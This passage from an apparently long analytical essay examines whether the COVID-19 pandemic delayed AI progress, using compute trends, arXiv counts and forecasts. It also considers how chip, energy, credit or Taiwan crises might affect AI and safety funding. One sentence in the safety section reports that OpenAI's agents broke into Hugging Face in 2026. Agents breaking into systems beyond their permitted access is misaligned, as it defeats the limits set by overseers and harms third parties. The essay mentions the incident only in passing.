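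GPT-4 was therefore about seven months late. But the compute of all notable models grew only 3.2x a year over the same period. At that rate, the expected compute was 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes GPT-4 about ten months early. GPT-4 counts as late only if the assumed growth rate is above about 4.5x a year.

The result also depends on the choice of model. The table repeats the calculation for Google's PaLM and its later model Gemini Ultra, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It also adds a third growth rate, the 4.2x a year that Epoch AI found for frontier models after 2018.

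| Model and release date | At 6.9x a year | At 4.2x a year | At 3.2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, April 2022 | 9 months late | 4 months late | on time |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 months late | 2 months early | 10 months early |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 11 months late | on time | 10 months early |

None of these growth rates is a good estimate of what would have happened without the pandemic. The 6.9x includes the rapid growth before 2018, which had probably ended by the time the virus appeared. The 3.2x includes many models that were never near the frontier. The 4.2x describes the period best, but it is partly based on models trained during the pandemic. If lockdowns had slowed the growth of compute, they would also have lowered that figure, and the calculation would not show the slowdown.

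A better baseline would use only models released between 2018 and February 2020, but that period had only about ten frontier models, too few to give a precise growth rate. Whatever caused the slowdown around 2018 could also have grown stronger or weaker in 2020 for reasons unrelated to the pandemic.

The growth rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the frontier trend, 5.9x to 8.0x, puts GPT-4 five to nine months late. The interval for all notable models, 2.7x to 3.8x, puts it four to 17 months early.

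Errors in the compute estimates matter about as much. When compute grows 4.2x a year, it doubles in ln(2)/ln(4.2) = 0.48 years, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two misplaces a model by about six months relative to the trend. If GPT-4 used half the compute that Epoch AI estimates, it was four months behind the trend instead of two months ahead.

Release dates also lag behind training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, and finished training GPT-3 sometime between January and May 2020. Against a trend of 6.9x a year, GPT-4 was seven months late measured by release dates, but only one to five months late measured by when training ended. Much of the apparent delay therefore came after the training run, when lockdowns and chip supply mattered less.

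The delay could have exceeded a year only if several of these estimates are wrong in the same direction, for example if GPT-4 used much less compute than Epoch AI thinks and the rapid growth of the mid-2010s had been about to resume.

### Did the number of papers fall short?

In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on academic productivity*, Casey, Mandel and Ray (2021) estimated how many papers researchers would have posted on arXiv in 2020 without the pandemic. They fitted a straight line and a seasonal pattern to the monthly counts from 2015 to 2019 and extended both to 2020. For computer science they predicted 51,673 papers, with a standard error of 4,047. Researchers posted 54,808, slightly more than predicted.

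That margin of error could still hide a moderate shortfall. The 95% range for the prediction goes up to about 59,600 papers. If computer scientists would have posted that many without the pandemic, the actual number was 8% lower. At 2020's growth rate of 24%, this would put them nearly five months behind.

A straight line also fits computer science poorly, because the field had been growing exponentially. The line implied growth of 17% in 2020. If the field would have grown by 30% without the pandemic, the same 54,808 papers would be 4% fewer than expected.

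CSET's score for AI publications is −0.4, while this result would be about +0.2 on the same scale. The two may differ partly because CSET's score covers AI rather than all of computer science. CSET's score also seems to cover only July to September 2020, and such short periods are easily distorted. For example, Casey and colleagues traced a jump in statistics papers in June 2020 mainly to two large conferences, including NeurIPS, that had postponed their deadlines from mid-May.

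Casey and colleagues warned that the full effect might come later, since many papers from 2020 reported work well under way before the pandemic. Contaldi (2026), who had an AI model carry out the analysis, found a pattern that fits this warning. Submissions to arXiv across all fields rose above their trend after April 2020, fell back from April 2021 and recovered only in mid-2022. In 2023 they were still 2 to 5% below the earlier trend. Since that trend grew 9% a year, the shortfall equals a delay of about three to seven months.

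The result is only indirect evidence about AI. Contaldi's separate counts for computer science begin in January 2022, too late to show whether that field had the same rise and fall. The recovery also coincided with a rapid expansion of AI research, and Contaldi could not distinguish the two.

### Comparing people, fields and countries

Economists often handle a missing counterfactual with a method called *difference-in-differences*. They compare how much two groups changed over the same period, when an event affected one of them more than the other:

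effect = change in the more affected group − change in the less affected group

Suppose researchers with young children publish 100 papers before a lockdown and 90 after it, while a similar group without children goes from 100 to 105. The estimated effect of having children at home is −15 papers. Cheap borrowing and new scientific ideas affect both groups, so they cancel out. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

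*Gender Inequality in Research Productivity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) used the different dates on which countries locked down to compare the output of women and men before and after lockdown. The comparison would be misleading if one group had expected the lockdown and rushed to finish its papers.

*How have COVID‐19 stringency measures changed scholarly activity?* compared 23 countries and found that those with stricter COVID-19 rules registered fewer clinical trials in 2021, relative to 2019 (correlation −0.45), but published more articles (0.59). Scientists who could not start new trials may have written up old results instead, but a comparison of 23 countries that differ in many other ways can't prove this.

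*Between panic and motivation* looked at Mediterranean countries and found no significant link between the number of COVID-19 cases and the change in output in the physical sciences, a category that probably includes computer science. But case numbers are a poor measure of disruption, because governments also closed universities in places with few cases.

Comparing closed universities with open ones would not have worked well either. In the April 2020 survey by Myers and colleagues, 91% of scientists said their institution had closed to non-essential staff, so there were few open ones. Scientists who reported a closure had lost only slightly more research time than those who did not.

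In a small experiment within the same survey, scientists predicted their own publications in 2020 and 2021, each assuming that the pandemic would last a randomly assigned one to eight more months. Random assignment made optimists and pessimists equally likely to get each number. Each extra month lowered the predicted number of publications by 0.63%. At that rate, another year of the pandemic would have reduced publications by about 7.6%, but scientists may be poor judges of their own future output.

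Comparing fields shows the effect of closed laboratories more clearly. Casey and colleagues counted 615 papers in experimental particle physics in 2020, a quarter below their prediction of 818, while computer science published 6% more than predicted. But nuclear physics experiments produced about as many papers as predicted. *Trends of research productivity across author gender and research fields* compared 94 fields with long-term forecasts and found that 56 fell short in 2020. If the pandemic had made no difference and the forecasts were unbiased, about 47 should have fallen short.

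The largest such study was in the life sciences. In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences*, Riccaboni and Verginer (2022) compared topics related to COVID-19 with unrelated ones and found that output on the unrelated topics dropped by 10 to 12%. An earlier version, Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), covered about 19,000 topics and showed that both groups had grown at the same rate from 2018 to 2019, which supports the comparison. However, COVID-19 research also drew scientists away from the unrelated topics, so those topics were not an untouched control group. When a scientist drops a heart study to work on COVID-19, one group loses a paper and the other gains one, which widens the gap by two. The method would also reveal little about AI, because only a small share of AI papers concerned the disease.

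None of these studies isolates AI, and only Casey et al. and Myers et al. give results for computer science. A study of AI researchers could use arXiv's author lists to compare people in countries with long and short school closures. Comparing the leading laboratories would be much harder, because there are so few of them and because San Francisco and London, where OpenAI and DeepMind are based, locked down within a week of each other.

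Even a perfect study of this kind would estimate only part of the pandemic's effect. It could show how much research time parents lost, but comparing groups would remove the effects of anything that reached everybody, such as the chip shortage and low interest rates.

### Which of Hwang's scenarios came true?

Hwang's three scenarios from July 2020 were an AI winter, a reshuffled research agenda and an AI spring. The table shows how the forecasting questions based on them resolved. The scores are CSET's trend departures, where scores between −0.3 and 0.3 count as no departure. The funding figures cover private American technology companies of all kinds, not only AI companies.

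| Metric | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers on arXiv | 10,808 in July–September (score −0.4) | Fewer than 26,000 in July–December |
| Machine-learning job postings | 39,364 in July–September (score −0.2) | More than 130,000 in July–December |
| Money raised | $40–60 billion in July–December (score −0.3) | $246.9 billion in the whole year |
| AI press releases that mention ethics | No result for 2020 | 3–4.5% |
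| New coauthor pairs, share of papers on reinforcement learning, share on fairness | Pending | Pending |

Hwang's own test is only whether a quantity rises or falls, and by that test the AI winter did not happen. AI publications and investment in AI companies both grew in 2020, and the fall in American job postings lasted only a year. Late 2020 looks a little worse when measured against the trend, since all three scores are below zero. CSET classifies the scores for publications and investment as moderate departures from the trend.

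The evidence that the pandemic changed priorities in AI is mixed. Investors moved money towards drug discovery and online services, and new funding for facial-recognition companies fell below its trend. But researchers seem to have kept working on the same subjects. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020), computer vision made up between 33 and 36% of AI papers in the second half of 2020, in line with its trend.

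Hwang had listed a drop in AI ethics research as another possible sign that research priorities had shifted. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. corporate press releases about AI* (2020), forecasters gave a 63% chance that more than 4.5% of AI press releases in 2021 would mention ethics, bias or fairness, but the actual share was lower. This shows that interest grew less than forecasters expected, but it doesn't show a decline. Press releases are also a weak measure of research.

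Funding and hiring in 2021 are consistent with a rebound. Forecasters had put only a 9% chance on more than 130,000 U.S. job postings requiring machine learning skills in the second half of the year (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *How many U.S. job postings requiring machine learning skills will be published*, 2021). They had put about a 13% chance on private U.S. technology companies raising $225 billion or more in 2021 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *How will annual money raised by private U.S. tech companies change*, 2021). The companies raised $246.9 billion, more than twice the annual rate of late 2020.

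In a RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) question, forecasters gave only a 1% chance that fewer than 26,000 papers would be posted to arXiv in the second half of 2021, but the total did fall below 26,000. The number of papers may still have grown, because 26,000 in six months would be 20% above the rate of July to September 2020.

One explanation for the shortage of papers is that projects lost in 2020 never reached publication. Another is that companies hired more researchers but published less of their work. CSET also found that the ratio of AI publications to job postings for researchers fell below its trend. The RAND Forecasting Initiative notes that publications can understate research activity when a field becomes less open, so if companies were keeping more of their work secret, researchers may have published fewer papers without doing less research.

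The forecasters may also have been too optimistic about papers in general. Open Philanthropy found that participants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus overestimated the growth of AI publications and compute but underestimated progress on benchmarks.

### No effect, a hidden delay or a net acceleration?

The case for no effect is strongest for the largest models. The growth of frontier compute slowed around 2018, before the pandemic, and GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both came out within about two months of the date the later trend predicts. Computer scientists also posted about as many papers in 2020 as Casey and colleagues predicted. But these records show only the net effect. They would look the same if lost research time had set the field back four months and extra money had moved it forward four.

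A *net acceleration* could have come from money and digital demand. Hu and Nishant (2025) reported for Reuters that venture capital activity reached its historic peak in 2021, when interest rates were near zero. Nvidia's data-centre sales, the jump in investment in AI for drug discovery and the surge in job postings are also easier to explain with the pandemic than without it.

The weak point of this reading is its assumption that more money led to faster progress. The compute used in the largest training runs did not grow faster after 2021, and OpenAI had secured its billion dollars from Microsoft before the pandemic. Some of the new money may have funded start-ups and data centres that mattered after 2022. But investment fell in 2022 as interest rates rose, which reversed part of the increase.

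The evidence on research best fits a small delay hidden by other growth. Scientists who did not work on COVID-19 started 36% fewer projects in 2020. If AI researchers also started fewer projects, the missing papers should have shown up about a year later, and both NeurIPS submissions and arXiv papers fell short of forecasts in 2021. The dip across arXiv until mid-2022 also fits. Secrecy, slower growth in a maturing field and over-optimistic forecasters could explain some of this, but not why scientists started fewer projects. A loss of a few months in exploratory research, with little or no delay to the largest training runs, is therefore more likely than a uniform slowdown.

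## Would a similar crisis have the same effect now?

A pandemic like COVID-19 would probably disrupt AI research less now than in 2020, because AI agents can do some of the work that lockdowns interrupted. A crisis that cut off chips, electricity or credit would probably do more damage, because AI now depends on building data centres on a vast scale. Both judgements are inferences, drawn mainly from economic models and from the energy crisis of 2026, during which AI investment kept growing.

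### What protected AI in 2020

The table lists five conditions that protected AI in 2020 and a crisis that would remove each of them. The last column is inference.

| Protection in 2020 | Crisis that would remove it | What would probably run short first |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers could work from home | A long failure of power or internet networks | Electricity for data centres |
| Chip factories and power plants were undamaged | A war over Taiwan or a long shipping failure | New AI chips and memory |
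| Few people of working age died | A much deadlier pandemic | Staff at factories, power plants and building sites |
| Governments could borrow and spend | A credit crisis without a rescue | Money for new data centres |
| Demand for digital services rose | A slump in which customers also cut their spending on AI | Revenue, then investment |

Home working matters less now than it did in 2020, because AI agents write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research. Illness and childcare do not interrupt the agents' work, so if researchers again lost a quarter of their research time, as scientists did in April 2020, agents could make up part of the loss.

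AI agents run on the same kinds of chips as the models they help build. A researcher without a GPU in 2020 could still read papers and write code on a laptop. If a data centre loses power now, the laboratory loses the use of both its equipment and the agents that do part of its work.

A deadlier pandemic would also affect people AI agents cannot replace. Roughly three-quarters of the Americans who died of COVID-19 were 65 or older, whereas the 1918 influenza killed unusually many people in their twenties and thirties. If a disease like the 1918 influenza kept engineers away from chip factories and electricians away from building sites, the supply of new computing capacity would fall first. Existing data centres need few staff, so they could probably keep running as long as power plants had enough operators.

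### Chips and memory in 2020 and 2026

Nvidia's revenue has grown thirteenfold since the first year of the pandemic, and data-centre sales now account for $193.7 billion of its $215.9 billion total (NVIDIA, 2026). Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is about ten times what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019.

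| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue (years to January 2021 and January 2026) | $16.7 billion | $215.9 billion |
| Share of that revenue from data centres | 40% | 90% |
| Chips at one leading site | 10,000, used to train GPT-3 | Equivalent to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100, a much faster chip |
| AI's place in the chip shortage | Small buyer | Takes about half of memory capacity |

The site in the last column is a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $35 billion and has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

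The amount of computing capacity added each quarter is still growing quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that it had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The current shortage is in memory chips, and AI is its main cause. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) reports an estimate by the market-research firm IDC that multi-year supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity. IDC expects no relief until late 2028. Samsung, one of the largest memory makers, also warned in August that the shortage could last until 2028, according to *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028* (Amir, 2026).

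So far, phone and computer buyers have borne much of the cost. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and by another 12.6% in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It also expects the average phone to cost 16.5% more in 2027.

Long contracts would protect AI companies at first if a new crisis cut memory production. Suppose AI companies had ordered 50 of every 100 units produced, and output fell by 20%. If they still received their full order, all other buyers together would drop from 50 units to 30, a loss of 40%. If AI companies had ordered only 5 units, other buyers would lose about 21%. Giving AI companies priority would therefore cause far more hardship elsewhere than it did in 2020, and governments might come under pressure to stop it.

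AI companies also have less room to grow by taking supply from others. If their use of memory doubled every nine months and total output stayed flat, they would need all of that output within nine months. Nvidia likewise has less room to shift supply between its own products. In 2020 it could favour data centres over gamers, but gaming now brings in only about 7% of its revenue.

### The energy crisis of 2026

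The war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026 is a partial test of how a shipping failure affects AI. It disrupted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and cut off much of the world's helium supply, about a third of which normally comes from Qatar. Chipmakers use helium for cooling and for detecting leaks.

By late March the shortage had begun to affect some production, according to Reuters' *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* (2026). South Korea, where SK hynix and Samsung make much of the world's memory, bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking* cites one consultant's estimate that chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply, though a Taiwanese analyst thought TSMC had enough for several months. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics said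 a shortage could lead chipmakers to favour AI chips, because those chips earn them more.

In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) found no immediate threat to chip production and predicted that the AI investment boom would continue. The boom did continue. Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that in October the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 because AI investment was offsetting the energy shock, even though oil had stayed above $100 a barrel.

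The figures on computing capacity show no clear damage either. Epoch AI found some signs that growth was slowing further, but the signs were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. As with the pandemic, growth might have been faster without the crisis.

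The world got through the first months partly because shippers rerouted some of the oil and governments drew down emergency stocks. *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (金融界, 2026) reports the IMF's warning that shrinking energy reserves and high public debt could weaken the response to another shock. A second crisis soon after this one could therefore do more damage than the first. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF's forecast assumes shipments through the strait will resume by March 2027.

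### Taiwan and the power supply

A war over Taiwan would be a much more severe test, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. Chatham House (2026) argues that a Taiwan crisis would hurt the world economy far more than the disruption in the Gulf. Insurance Journal (2026) published estimates that a war would reduce first-year GDP by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea. Erickson (2024) expects that fighting or an embargo would disrupt chip supplies much more than the worst phase of the pandemic did.

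None of these estimates covers AI progress itself. A rough calculation shows how much AI now depends on new chip deliveries. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year. If deliveries stopped for a year and the existing chips kept working, capacity at the end would be about 38% (1/2.6) of what it would otherwise have been.

A long power failure would disrupt AI training sooner than a halt in chip deliveries, because existing chips can't run without electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. The data centres are spread over many regions, so a local blackout would stop only some of them. In a wider emergency, though, grid operators might cut off data centres to keep homes and hospitals supplied. A Texas law passed in 2025 provides for such cuts at large new sites.

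Governments that see AI as strategic might instead protect it by giving laboratories priority for chips or power. In January 2021 Germany's economy minister lobbied Taiwan on behalf of carmakers, but in January 2026 the United States and Taiwan issued a joint statement on cooperation over AI and chips. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes the statement as a sign of the technology's importance to both.

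The same status makes AI a target. Lawfare suggests that Chinese leaders could look for ways to slow American AI progress if they believed the United States was close to a breakthrough. The pandemic was not aimed at AI, so 2020 is a poor guide to a conflict in which one side wants to damage the other's AI industry.

### A credit crisis without a rescue

In 2020, the largest technology companies paid for much of the AI research out of their own revenue. That is becoming harder. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

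Epoch AI compared this spending with the cash the five companies earn from their operations. Since 2023, spending had grown by about 70% a year and operating cash by about 23% a year. On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026, though Epoch AI describes this as a simple extrapolation. The companies would then have to fund any further growth in spending from savings, loans or new shares.

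A credit crisis would affect some companies much earlier than others. Oracle was already spending more than it earned from operations, while on the same trends Microsoft would not reach that point until about the third quarter of 2028. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's cash left after investment had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reported that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and that Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds. All five companies in Epoch AI's comparison were still profitable, so they could probably borrow for longer than a start-up could.

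The IMF has looked at what would happen if the boom ended. In one of its three scenarios, AI disappoints investors, American investment and Asian exports fall, and world growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) notes that the IMF does not present this as a forecast or say which scenario is most likely. In another scenario, demand for AI is real but chipmakers cannot keep up, which temporarily raises inflation and interest rates.

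Such a crash would reverse what happened in 2020, when rescue money and online demand helped AI while the rest of the economy shrank. AI investment is now supporting world growth, so if that investment collapsed, there might be no other boom to offset the loss. Governments also have more debt now and might struggle to repeat a rescue worth almost 12% of world GDP.

The effect on AI research could take years to appear. In *AI stocks could crash*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suggested that a 50% fall in AI share prices might delay transformative AI by a couple of years. In a later reply to a reader, he added that past investment had already determined much of the near-term growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have attracted new money. He also noted that companies were paying for more of their computing with debt than when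 he wrote the post, which makes a fall in share prices more likely to reduce investment.

The events of 2022 support part of this argument. Nvidia's share price fell by about 60%, according to Todd, but OpenAI still finished training GPT-4 that August on chips that were already in place.

Recovery could be slower now because the projects are larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build a system and having it work. On that estimate, longer lead times alone would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. A company that cancelled a project in a crisis would therefore wait longer for its replacement than Meta did for the cluster it planned in 2020.

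The data centres would still exist after a crash. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn those that lose their commercial purpose into a public cloud and pay for research that companies stop funding. Laboratories divide their computing power between customers and research, so a fall in customer demand could even free chips for research in the short run. But laboratories would also lose the revenue that pays for their next clusters.

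### How much would a compute shortage slow progress?

Estimates of the damage depend mainly on how closely research speed follows compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress:

research speed ∝ √(research compute)

Halving research compute would then slow progress by 29%. Without the crisis, capacity would have grown 2.6x over the year, so research would have been √2.6, or about 1.6, times as fast at the end as at the start. With no chip deliveries, capacity would not grow, and research would end the year at 62% of that speed. Over the whole year, laboratories would make about 22% less progress, if research kept a fixed share of compute and better AI did not itself speed up research.

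Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a much more pessimistic result. They study the *time horizon* of AI agents, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of the software tasks, in terms of how long they take people, that an agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate. Their model links the two:

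future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If a crisis halved the growth of compute for a year, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of seven, and progress would be six months behind by the end of the year. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would eventually stop growing too.

The researchers applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028 even without a disaster. Under those projections, AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed.

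This pessimism comes from the model's assumption that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that only compute limits how many they find. In the model, more or better researchers, human or AI, make no difference. It therefore rules out a rapid acceleration in which AI improves its own software without more chips.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, and about 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers used compute. But the relationship flattened for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

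It is still unclear whether researchers can make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that the answer depends on how one models the data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the basic version, labour and compute are substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips could keep making progress by putting more effort into each experiment. In a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are complements, and extra researchers would mostly wait for chips.

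AI agents make substitution harder than these terms suggest, because their labour also uses compute. Kaplan observes that better algorithms have dominated recent progress, but finding them may require many experiments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a sharp cut in investment would substantially slow the growth of training compute and leave progress more dependent on algorithms, but the report does not estimate the length of the delay.

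Under these models, it seems plausible that a one-year hardware crisis would delay AI progress by several months. That would be a larger effect than the pandemic had on the largest training runs, which show little or no sign of a delay.

### Is safety work more exposed than in 2020?

A travel ban that cancelled workshops would probably do less harm to AI safety work now, because the field is much larger and newcomers can enter it through online courses. However, safety work has become more vulnerable to a fall in AI share prices.

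Some safety work still has to be done on site. After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a researcher from Redwood Research and two from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. A lockdown could delay such an investigation unless the company let outsiders view sensitive records from home.

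Funding is far larger now than in 2020, when Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave roughly $19 million to AI work. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving will give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than half of the roughly $1.8 billion total for all funders with an estimate. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice.

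More of the next wave of donations will depend on the value of AI companies. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, discusses a projection that AI wealth will bring about $40 billion a year in new donations to all causes. The projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public. The Next Web points out that if AI shares fell, the budget for independent checks on AI would shrink too.

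In 2020, safety organisations such as CHAI had money they could not spend. A credit crisis now could force them to cut staff. Capabilities work would also lose money, but perhaps later, because companies could keep using data centres they had already built, while a safety group might lose its grant at the next renewal. This is inference, and foundations with large reserves could keep safety groups funded.

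Todd also expects a crash to damage the field's reputation. People who had warned about powerful AI might look like alarmists, and new safety laws could become harder to pass for some years, even if AI systems kept improving.

Safety researchers also compete with customers and capabilities teams for compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes, in one scenario, that a laboratory gives 5% of its compute to safety research, 50% to capabilities research and 45% to customers. If this laboratory lost 30% of its compute and cut every use equally, safety research would drop to 3.5% of the original total. The laboratory could keep it at 5% by taking only another 1.5 percentage points from the other uses. It could also cut safety research to zero, but that would make up for only a sixth of the lost compute.
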